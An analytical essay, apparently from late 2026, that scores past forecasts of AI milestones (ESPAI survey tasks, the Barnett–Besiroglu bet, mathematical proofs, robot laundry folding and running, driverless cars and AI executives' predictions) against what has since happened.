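The ESPAI item requires AI to generate and prove publishable theorems routinely, so one or two spectacular proofs would not satisfy it. Better evidence came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Quanta Magazine, which counted 377 results in the release, reported that most of them came from a single prompt, according to Torres. A week later Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026), all specialists in formal proof, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Their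 essay is largely a warning against formalizing mathematics too hastily.

The quality of the papers is less certain than their number. By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three because of a sign error. In Buzzard's count on Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. One such paper gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Buzzard called the corollary impressive in itself. He had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but nobody had yet run them on many of the papers.

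In research mathematics, AI must also come up with the theorems it proves. In August 2026 Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found and proved a different result. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, this result raised a lower bound in a related question about the zeta function's zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says Claude then offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, told TechSpot that this was further evidence that AI could do interesting research and not only solve the problems people gave it.

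AI has therefore proved theorems in bulk and chosen at least one good theorem itself. Nobody has shown that it routinely does both at the standard of the top journals, and those journals' referees will need a long time to judge 722 papers. The survey asked only about feasibility, so AI has probably reached the milestone, about 19 years before the median forecast, but this is less certain than the verdict on long-standing problems. The same straight-line estimate gives a probability of about 7% by October 2026, or 3.9 bits of surprise.

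### What mathematicians expected

No survey recorded what mathematicians expected of AI on these problems, but some commented publicly in the months before. On 3 September the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes "increasingly realistic", and worried that it might spoil the problem as a source of new ideas. OpenAI's agents found their proof two days later. After the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute said that anticipation had been growing because of both recent breakthroughs in the field and the new technology.

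Expectations for the Riemann hypothesis were much lower. After Claude's result in August, Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, saw "no pathway" from Claude's approaches to the hypothesis, even on a very optimistic view. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof either. All three may have been right about those techniques, because the November proof took a different route. But the proof came within three months, so anyone who had inferred that it was far off was wrong.

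Metaculus forecasters updated faster than these remarks suggest, but still too slowly. Their median for the Riemann hypothesis was 2059 in November 2025. By Mowshowitz's account, it was in the 2040s in July 2026 and around 2035 just before the announcement. He cautions that many people do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. AI forecasts were no better, and Mowshowitz shows one in which Claude gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days.

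The Riemann hypothesis also helps in judging whether people notice only the successes. An AI developer can try hundreds of open problems and announce the ones that suit its system, so a list of solved problems exaggerates how capable AI is on an average one. This was a fair objection to the unit distance and Jacobian conjecture results, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He argued that it does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because for decades people had named it in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. Some commentators have shortened their forecasts for such AI since the proof. The hypothesis was indeed a standard example long before anyone knew which problems AI would solve. However, OpenAI tried all the open Millennium Prize problems in September and announced a solution to one.

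### Problems still open

In late November 2026 Yam News listed the Millennium Prize problems that remained open. The best known is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. The Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, on which OpenAI has published partial results, concern the geometry of solutions to polynomial equations. The fourth is the remaining half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. In November 2025 the median Metaculus forecasts for a solution were May 2052 for Yang–Mills and September 2072 for P versus NP.

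After the Riemann proof, traders on real-money prediction markets raised the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50% in about a week. They put the chance of it happening before the end of 2026 at 16%. Mowshowitz thought that traders had overreacted and that 16% was too high, but that their odds for 2029 and later were too low.

An AI proof of the Hodge conjecture would be harder to certify than the Riemann proof was. Lean's library already contained a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Mathematicians would have to read those definitions themselves before they could trust any proof.

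## The researcher surveys scored as whole lists

People mostly discuss AI milestones after AI has reached them, so famous cases such as olympiad gold and the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis may give a misleading picture of how accurate forecasts have been. A list written in advance is a fairer test because the scorer must also count failures and forgotten tasks. ESPAI's 2016 list has 32 tasks, including the Putnam, simple Python, telephone banking, a school history essay, a five-kilometre race for robots and the video game Angry Birds.

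The choice of tasks still matters. Games were a major subject of AI research in 2016, and eight of the 32 tasks involve them. The same researchers might have looked more or less pessimistic on a list with fewer games and more writing tasks.

### How ESPAI produces a date

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI), AI Impacts looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading machine-learning venues and offered them $50 each to respond. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, compared with 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and those in industry were 61% as likely, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that these differences greatly changed the results.

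The 2023 round repeated all 32 tasks from 2016, with minor edits, and added seven. Each respondent saw four of the 39, so each task received about 250 answers. The smooth curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each answer's three points is a gamma distribution, Fᵢ(t), which gives the probability that the task is feasible within t years. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually passes near the three points and not exactly through them. The group's forecast is the average of the n individual curves:

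F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

A minority who give very distant dates can make the group's median date much later. If one respondent in three thinks a task is a century away, the group's average probability reaches 50% only when the other two are at 75%. Levermore and Alexander each scored the 2016 list using the median of the individual answers instead, which is less sensitive to such a minority.

People who estimate probabilities for fixed years generally imply later dates than people who name years, but the effect is less regular for single tasks than for HLMI. Levermore compared the two sets of answers for ten tasks and found that the fixed-year answers implied a later date for five, the same date for three and an earlier date for two. His score covers only the answers that named years, so the forecasts he tested probably give slightly earlier dates than the survey as a whole. The earliest fixed-year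 answers, for ten years ahead, could not be checked until 2026.

### Levermore's score

To estimate how many tasks the researchers expected AI to achieve by February 2023, Levermore sorted the tasks by their approximate probability and added the probabilities up:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9.4

He counted ten. Even if the tasks were independent, chance would typically move the count by about two in either direction, so the close match is partly luck.

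He also calculated a Brier score for the researchers' forecasts, and for altered versions in which every date was nearer or further away.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times as far away | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Every date 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times nearer | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times nearer | 0.29 |
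| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

The score gets worse whether the dates are moved nearer or further away, as expected if they were about right on average. Levermore concluded that this slightly favoured the researchers' dates over forecasts more than 1.5 times nearer or further away.

The smaller differences in the table depend on single rulings. Two days after publishing, Levermore reversed his rulings on two tasks, deciding that AI had not beaten the best players of the strategy game StarCraft but could explain its moves in computer games. The count stayed at ten, but the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft ruling did not affect the score, because its 50% forecast scores 0.25 whichever way it turns out. The whole rise came from the other task, which he had scored as a 10% forecast. That one ruling changed the score by almost as much as moving every date 1.2 times nearer.

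Another disputed ruling concerns the history essay, which had to earn high marks and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore ruled that AI had not achieved this, because he could find no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks. In the comments under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a reader reported asking ChatGPT for an essay on the survey's example, whaling and the industrial revolution. A history teacher gave it 5 out of 9. Levermore later said that GPT-4 probably met the standard, but he did not change his scoring because GPT-4 came out after his cut-off. Counting the essay as achieved would raise the score to 0.24.

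Levermore thought his rounding penalised the researchers unfairly, but it made less difference than he feared. Drawing straight lines between their points instead gives a score of about 0.22, because a heavier penalty for tasks such as Angry Birds cancels the gain on tasks such as Python.

The researchers' score of 0.21 reflects their sense of the overall pace more than their ability to pick which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 30% chance would have scored 0.215, although choosing 30% in advance would have taken some skill. Shuffling the dates gives an average score of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the researchers did. Levermore shuffled the dates only once and got 0.31, which is worse than the average, and he saw that score as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest.

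### Alexander's criticism

Alexander graded the 2016 list in the magazine Asterisk and reached nearly the same verdict as Levermore, counting the same ten tasks plus the history essay. He judged that the researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and that only one result, the failure to beat people at Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. He wrote that he would have been in awe of them if he had not seen the 2022 round.

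In that round a mostly new group of researchers answered the same questions, and their median dates for several tasks were years after AI had already done them. These are Alexander's dates for some of the tasks:

| Task | AI first did it | Median date in 2016 survey | Median date in 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write simple Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
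| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

Respondents who found an already achieved task on a survey about the future may have assumed that the question meant something harder. Alexander therefore looked at five tasks that, according to his judges, ChatGPT first achieved three months after the survey closed. The researchers' median forecasts for these ranged from four to ten years. By ESPAI's definition, all five were already feasible during the survey, since a laboratory managed them within a year. The curve-fitting that keeps every median in the future does not explain these forecasts, because Alexander used the respondents' own median answers, and a few people did answer zero.

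Alexander also reports that nine tasks came earlier than the 2022 group expected and none came late. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because he made it in 2023 and the earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024, so no task could yet have been late. Stronger evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming when they did. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks, with Angry Birds first, also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

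He suspects that respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something fairly hard, whatever the year. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years, which fits this suspicion. If people always name the same distance, their dates slip by a year every year, and they look accurate only when the true date happens to be that far away. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median slip was three years, halfway between the zero expected if respondents kept the same dates and the six expected if they kept the same distances. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in 2025, Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier.

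Some slipping is reasonable, however, because forecasters should name a later date when the predicted one passes and AI still cannot do the task, as happened with StarCraft. The tasks that AI had already achieved are better evidence for Alexander's explanation, because their dates should have moved earlier.

### The shift between 2022 and 2023

After ChatGPT's release, the researchers' forecast dates moved earlier. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the median date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Because the surveys were about 14 months apart, the average task was more than two years closer in the second survey than in the first. If respondents had kept placing each task the same number of years away, their dates would have moved about a year later.

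Most of the individual shifts were small compared with the disagreement among respondents. Only seven of the 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, though that is more than the one or two expected by chance. All seven were towards earlier dates, and the largest was about six years, for writing a bestselling novel or story. The 2023 survey drew on more venues than its predecessor, but respondents from the two original venues gave answers similar to everyone else's, so the change in the sample probably does not explain the shift.

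This revision was modest, given that the group's previous forecasts had just missed by years. The researchers still gave dates between 2024 and 2033 for tasks that AI had already done, though in this round those dates are partly due to the fitted curves.

### Writing a machine-learning paper

Two of the tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 concern the respondents' own work. One is to replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference, to the standards of an existing reproducibility contest. The other is to take a one-sentence research question, carry out a study and write a paper good enough for such a conference. The AI must do both without further human input. The respondents gave AI an even chance of replicating a study within 12 years, by about 2035, and of producing an original paper within 19 years, by about 2042.

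Only six of the 39 tasks had median dates more than ten years away. Four of them were research in machine learning or mathematics, and the other two were wiring a house and working out the laws of a virtual world. When asked separately which occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, researchers most often named one in computing and mathematics. They may understand the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's, or they may exaggerate them. AI has probably now done the two tasks they placed last, both in mathematics, which suggests that they exaggerated the difficulty of at least those two.

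No one has formally judged whether AI can do the two machine-learning tasks, replicating a published paper and producing an original one. Replication should be easier because the published paper supplies a method and a result to aim for. An original paper is harder to judge, since acceptance depends on reviewers who often disagree, and a single accepted paper could be the best of hundreds of attempts. If the probabilities rose in a straight line from zero in October 2023, the researchers' forecasts imply that replication had about a 13% chance of being feasible by late 2026, and an original paper about 8%. If both tasks are already feasible, the surprises are 2.9 and 3.6 bits, similar to those for the mathematical tasks. If neither is, the forecasts could still be right.

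### The 2016 list in late 2026

In 2023, Levermore thought he would probably update his scoring a year later, but no new scoring of the list seems to have appeared. AI Impacts has since published a reanalysis of the 2023 answers and a guide to its methods. A cautious tally is still possible, though several entries rest on judgement rather than a public test.

| Status in late 2026 | Tasks | Number |
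|---|---|---|
| Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore | Grouping unfamiliar images; showing a scene from a new angle; transcribing speech; sorting long lists (disputed); simple Python (disputed); three kinds of factual question; explaining game moves (disputed); poker | 10 |
| Probably achieved since | School history essay; translating as well as a fluent amateur; the Putnam; publishable theorems (disputed) | 4 |
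| Disputed or untested | Telephone banking; recognising an object seen once; reading aloud like an actor; a top-forty song; a convincing Taylor Swift song; a bestselling novel or story; two tasks with unfamiliar languages; the laws of a virtual world | 9 |
| Unachieved in February 2023, and best judged separately | Six game tasks and three physical tasks | 9 |

The nine tasks are disputed or untested for different reasons. A song can be good enough for the top forty without getting there, because success also depends on promotion and on what listeners think of AI music. The telephone-banking system must not annoy customers more than a human operator would, which only a bank could measure. The test with unfamiliar languages needs a language that is absent from the training data, and laboratories have little reason to set up such a test.

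Ten years after the survey, 28 of the 32 tasks have reached their median forecast dates. With the extra year Levermore allowed, the 15 tasks with medians of exactly ten years would be due in 2027. Linear interpolation between the researchers' three points for each task gives an expected total of 18 or 19 tasks achieved by 2026. In the tally, 14 tasks are achieved or probably achieved, so accepting four or five of the disputed tasks would match the expected total, even if AI had done none of the remaining games and physical tasks.

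That match would hide two errors in opposite directions. For the 23 tasks in the first three rows, the researchers expected about 12 successes, and AI has probably had between 14 and 23. For the nine games and physical tasks, they expected about six, and Levermore counted none in 2023. He already noted then that text and programming were ahead of the forecasts while games and robotics were behind. Of the four tasks with median dates after 2026, AI has probably done two, the Putnam and publishable theorems, both decades early.

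### A bet on seven milestones

A second fixed list comes from people who were sceptical of rapid progress. In April 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong gave AI a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones and bet, at even odds, that no more than one would arrive by 1 January 2026. They also offered a second bet with a deadline of 2030, in which the other side would risk three dollars to win one. One person took each bet, with $500 at stake on the first and $1,500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 on the second.

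| Milestone | Arrived before 2026? |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every one of MMLU's 57 subjects | No clear ruling |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Yes, September 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS problems, first attempt | No clear ruling |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, July 2025 |
| A training run using over 10^30 operations, or hardware worth $1 billion | No clear ruling |
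| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | Apparently not |
| Tesla's self-driving system making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Apparently not |

Olympiad gold was the second milestone to be met, so the sceptics would have lost the first bet in July 2025 even on the strictest reading of the other five. Both men had already conceded in 2023. Barnett did so before any two milestones had clearly been met, because he had come to expect to lose.

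Barnett's loss was not very surprising by the standards of the olympiad forecasts. Accepting even odds implies a probability of losing of up to 50%, so a loss carries at least one bit of surprise. To win, he also needed at least six of the seven milestones to fail. If the milestones were independent and equally likely, even odds would imply only about a 23% chance of meeting each one. Barnett said he had never been very confident of winning. He also thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, which he took because the odds were in his favour.

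Several readers objected that the offer did not contradict the forum post that had prompted it. The 2030 bet made sense only for someone at least 75% confident that two milestones would arrive, but the post's claim was only that danger was more than 30% likely. People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to lock up money until after it. The small number of takers was therefore poor evidence that few people expected rapid progress.

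Barnett later reviewed the list and was shocked at how poorly he had judged most of it. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH and downloaded the problems only after Minerva's result. He estimated that about 80% of them needed only routine methods. He had missed that incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests, and that computing power would easily meet the training-run milestone if the existing trend continued. He had also wanted the Tesla milestone to represent human-level driving, without realising that most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. He still thought the two of them had been fundamentally right about only one of the seven milestones, the dishwashing robot.

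## Forecasts that AI has met late or not at all

Levermore counted nine game and physical tasks from the 2016 survey that AI had not managed by February 2023, though researchers had expected some of them to be among the first it would manage. The table gives two median forecasts for six of the nine, with dates counted from the survey in May and June 2016. One median is from the researchers who were asked to name years. The other is from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which combines the answers from both ways of asking.

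| Task | Even chance (named years) | Even chance (all answers) | 90% chance (named years) | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | Mid-2020 | Mid-2019 | Mid-2022 | Not done by 2023, feasibility unclear |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | Mid-2021 | Mid-2022 | Mid-2026 | Not done by 2023, probably feasible |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | Mid-2021 | Start of 2023 | Mid-2026 | Not done by 2023, probably feasible |
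| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Start of 2022 | Start of 2022 | Mid-2026 | Close |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Mid-2026 | Late 2024 | Mid-2031 | Probably not feasible |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | Mid-2026 | Early 2028 | Mid-2036 | Feasible by April 2026 |

### The five-kilometre race

In April 2026 a two-legged robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than any person has, steering itself and finishing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). At its average pace, the robot would cover five kilometres in just under 12 minutes, while the human record for that distance is about 12 and a half minutes.

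Nobody has staged the exact race that the survey describes. At the Beijing event, one robot fell at the start line and another hit a barrier, according to Michigan Public's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record* (2026). Only about 40% of the robots navigated autonomously. A remote-controlled robot finished first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the scoring rules favoured autonomy. Two more self-navigating Honor robots finished in about 51 and 53 minutes, so the winner's time was not a fluke. Robots then beat human records on the track in August. One ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, more than a minute faster than the human record, in an event that required full autonomy, according to Yicai Global's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026).

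The survey asked only about feasibility, so AI met this milestone by April 2026. That is a month or two before the median forecast among researchers who named years, and almost two years before the median of all answers. A year earlier, the milestone had looked likely to be met late. The winner of the 2025 half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, nearly three times the human record. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI respondents' forecast for the race had already moved earlier by about three and a half years, one of the few statistically significant shifts on the list.

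### Folding laundry

Robots were still much slower than shop workers at folding laundry when the median forecast date passed. Michigan Public (2022) reported in October that SpeedFolding, a two-armed system from researchers in California and Germany, had set a new record of 30 to 40 garments an hour, with a 93% success rate. Earlier systems had managed three to six an hour.

In two results from September 2026, robots folded garments about four times as fast as SpeedFolding. The company XYZ cut its robot's folding time from about 50 seconds to about 25, with a 96% success rate, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026). *RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026) describes a robot that spread out and folded two crumpled garments it had never handled before, in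 24.56 and 26.29 seconds. Two demonstrations are too few to give a success rate.

Neither result includes a timed shop worker, so it is hard to say how close 25 seconds is to a worker's speed. A dry-cleaning company quoted by Michigan Public estimates that a person takes about 20 minutes to fold an average load. If a load has about 15 garments, that is 80 seconds each, and the new robots are already much faster than someone folding at home. Shop workers fold all day, so they are presumably faster than someone at home too. A robot that takes 25 seconds might match them on some garments, but nobody has shown that it would match them on everything a shop sells.

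Other companies have put reliability ahead of speed. Gobano's towel-folding robot works at 68% of a person's rate but succeeded 99.5% of the time over an 18-hour shift in a French industrial laundry, according to the company's figures in DeGeurin. It folded only white towels, which are among the easiest items in a laundry.

Dyna Robotics reported 99.4% success and 60% of human throughput for its robot DYNA-1, which folded more than 800 napkins in 24 hours, according to The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours*. If the robot worked at 60% of a person's pace over the 24 hours, the person took about a minute per napkin, which seems slow. Companies choose the human worker in such comparisons, so the percentages deserve some caution.

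In the broadest test so far, in autumn 2026, Sunday's robot Memo folded 1,860 garments over 121 sessions in 20 homes that were new to it. It worked without remote control for 99.8% of the time. These are the company's figures, reported by 周 (2026) in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. Memo runs on the ACT-2 model, which in its July preview took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, slower than SpeedFolding in 2022. Since then, robots have improved more at coping with unfamiliar rooms and clothes than in speed, but of these the survey question mentions only speed.

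Products on sale are even slower. Weave Robotics' Isaac 0 takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry, according to Electronics360 (2026). Another home robot, Neo, attempts the job while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it, so it would not count.

Laundry folding is almost five years late, and AI has still not quite matched a shop worker's speed. It may already be feasible, however, because a well-funded laboratory might be able to reach that speed within a year. If it is not feasible, the 2016 researchers were badly wrong. If we allow a year for a public success to appear and draw a straight line between their 50% and 90% dates, they gave only about a 14% chance of waiting this long. That is a surprise of 2.8 bits, somewhat less than the 3.5 bits for the XPT specialists' forecast of olympiad gold.

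Researchers had corrected much of this error by 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from that year in which the median answer was a 55% chance that robots would fold clothes as fast as shop staff within ten years. That implies an even chance by about 2028, so success in 2027 would be slightly earlier than the 2019 forecast but more than five years later than the 2016 one. Only 16 people answered the question, and a quarter of them put the chance at 27% or less.

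### LEGO sets

The LEGO milestone requires a robot with general-purpose hardware to build any set from the pieces and the instructions. No robot seems to have done this publicly, and results on similar tasks suggest that it is not yet feasible. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots could do in 2026, puts IKEA furniture assembly at the earliest of its five stages of development. In the best demonstration it found, a robot positioned planks of a single type, one of them fitted with special handles, and a person did all the screwing.

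LEGO is easier to assemble than furniture in some ways, because the bricks are rigid and need no tools. Epoch AI describes a robot that plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each. At that speed a 500-piece set would take just under four hours, which would be acceptable because the survey question sets no time limit.

Reliability over hundreds of steps is the harder part. If a robot places each piece correctly with probability p and cannot repair mistakes, it completes a set of n pieces with probability pⁿ. For 500 pieces, 99% reliability per piece gives less than a 1% chance of finishing, and 99.9% gives about 61%. A robot that corrects its mistakes could finish with lower reliability per piece, but "any set" also includes pieces and mechanisms it has never seen. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence succeeded about 52% of the time on a series of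 difficult household tasks, such as using a key.

How late the LEGO forecast is depends on which median is used. The median of the named-year answers was mid-2026, so with Levermore's year of grace the forecast is not overdue until mid-2027. It is already overdue, even with the grace year, if the combined answers are used, because their median was late 2024. The researchers who named years thought the milestone 90% likely by 2031, so their forecast could still prove accurate.

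### Games that laboratories stopped pursuing

The three game tasks have the earliest forecast dates. Angry Birds had the shortest combined median forecast of all 32 tasks, at three years, partly because it already had an annual AI competition. In the 2019 survey, researchers still gave AI a median 90% chance of achieving the task within ten years. The task is now more than six years past its named-year median.

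AI has come close to meeting the survey's conditions for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in October 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of players. But the very best players were still better, and AlphaStar received data about units directly from the game, while the survey allows only a video of the screen. DeepMind did not go on to challenge the champions under the survey's conditions. AI has since become far better at interpreting images, so a leading laboratory could probably close both gaps within a year if it tried.

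The Atari task tests how quickly a system learns. The program that made Atari famous in AI research used hundreds of hours of play to beat professional testers at 47% of the games. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero matched or beat a human reference score on at least half of a set of 26 games after two hours of play. The survey's task allows only 20 minutes, but it requires beating only novices, and on a different set of games. This too was probably feasible some time ago, though nobody seems to have run the test.

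Because ESPAI asks what a laboratory could do, whether or not it chooses to, the absence of a success is informative only if somebody would have tried. Let p be the probability that a task is feasible, judged before looking for public successes, and q the probability that someone would have publicly done it if it were. If there has been no success, the probability that it is feasible falls to:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

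Suppose p is 50%. For a task that many companies are racing to do, q might be 90%, and their failure cuts the probability of feasibility to 9%. For a game that laboratories have abandoned, q might be 10%, and the probability falls only to 47%. The long absence of a reported success in StarCraft is therefore very weak evidence against feasibility. AlphaStar's record is much better evidence, and it suggests that the task is feasible. Angry Birds has no comparable near miss, so a reader could reasonably judge it feasible or infeasible.

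The games on the 2016 list are hard to score. Counting them as failures makes the researchers look too optimistic about AI's abilities, when their mistake may have been to assume that laboratories would stay interested in the games. It would also be wrong to count them as successes, because AI has never done them. Leaving them out is probably fairest, but it removes three of the most prominent cases in which forecasts seemed too early.

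### Driverless vehicles

Elon Musk made the best-known forecast about driverless cars. In April 2019 he told Tesla's investors that he was very confident of "autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year". Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, about four and a half years late. The service covered part of Austin, Texas, and each car had an employee in the passenger seat. Tesla apparently also missed its milestone in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet.

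Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless ride service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. So the technology existed in one favourable place at about the time Musk had named, but extending it was slow. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States, all of them Waymo's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

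The LEAP panel forecast this share for 2027 and 2030, counting only vehicles at "Level 4" or above, which can drive without a person ready to take over, at least within a set area. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%. From 0.27% at the end of 2024, that requires the share to triple every year. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, assumed that it would double every year:

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027, and 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

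By late 2026, the share would be about 1% on Mayland's assumption and about 2.4% on the experts'. Either way, driverless cars would carry a small fraction of passengers seven years after Musk's forecast. The LEAP question is unresolved.

Mayland gave regulation and physical limits as the reasons for his lower figure. Unlike software that solves olympiad problems, driverless cars need approval in one place after another and can injure people when they fail. A company also has to build the cars and pay for them, and an accident can set it back. An accident had already set back Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later.

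In 2016 the ESPAI researchers also gave an even chance that machines could do a lorry driver's whole job better and more cheaply than people by 2027. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10.2 years, which ended in about August 2026. Those who had studied in North America gave 10.6 years, which ends around the new year, and those who had studied in Europe gave 13.2. The company Aurora announced its first driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but driving one motorway route is a small part of what lorry drivers do. The median date for the whole group will probably pass without a clear success, though the question was whether machines could do the job, and a laboratory might get further than the public services suggest.

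### Forecasts by company leaders

The heads of AI companies have made bolder forecasts than the survey respondents, usually in a sentence or two and without criteria for judging them. These are four with deadlines in 2025 or 2026:

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed on any broad reading |
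| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | The first AI agents may "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | No agreed test |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2025 | The company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem | Mid-2026 | Another company did it about two months later |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Depends on whose code |

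Musk's forecast is the only one of the four about general ability, and it failed. In July 2025 the best models could not solve the olympiad's sixth problem, though several teenagers did. At the time, robots folded clothes more slowly than shop workers. Musk could reply that "smarter" does not include folding, or that AI already knew more than any one person, and the forecast's wording allows either reply.

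Altman wrote that agents "may" have this effect, so almost no outcome could have proved him wrong. Amodei gave a number and a date but did not specify whose code he meant. He said in October 2025 that his forecast was true within Anthropic, but it was not true for programmers as a whole. Naming the companies or the kind of code in advance would have made it easier to hold him to account.

Hassabis came closest. He was speaking of his own company, DeepMind, and press reports later suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September 2026, roughly 20 months after he spoke, so his forecast was wrong about DeepMind but off by a couple of months for AI in general. The LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a probability of only about 20% for 2030. Mayland gave 40% and said Hassabis's statement influenced his figure most. Giving the statement real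 weight, rather than dismissing it as hype, made his forecast better than the panel's.

For 2027, however, Mayland gave only 2% because, as he reads the rules, the LEAP question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. No proof from 2026 can meet those conditions by the end of 2027. If the organisers apply the rules that way, the panel's 10% for 2027 will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01, although AI had already done the mathematics. The same forecast would receive a poor score of 0.81 if the mathematical achievement itself decided the question.

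### Why the late items were late

Most of the late robotics milestones require a robot to handle objects. Robots are better at moving around, as the half-marathon shows, and Epoch AI makes the same distinction. Robots that mainly move around already deliver food in several cities and carry goods in warehouses. Most robots that must grip, fold or assemble things remain in laboratories, except where the surroundings can be designed around them. For example, Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan picks items at close to human speed, but it barely moves and works in an area without people.

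Scarce data is one likely cause. Minerva could train on billions of words of mathematics already online, but nobody had been recording the forces and finger movements of people folding shirts, so companies have to produce such data themselves. At Physical Intelligence, a person typically controls the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model can learn it, according to an interview in Scientific American. This obstacle may be shrinking, as Sunday reports that its model learned each of four new folding techniques from a single demonstration and then applied them to a garment it had not seen in that training.

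However, Sunday also says that a product needs more reliability than such one-off demonstrations show. A mathematical system can make a thousand attempts and submit one that passes a check, as the programming systems did, but a robot cannot undo tearing a shirt or dropping a plate. Epoch AI reports success rates above 99% for warehouse picking, where the task is simple and the setting stable. In other settings, it considers the main bottleneck to be coping with new objects and places, and it found that few demonstrations test this ability.

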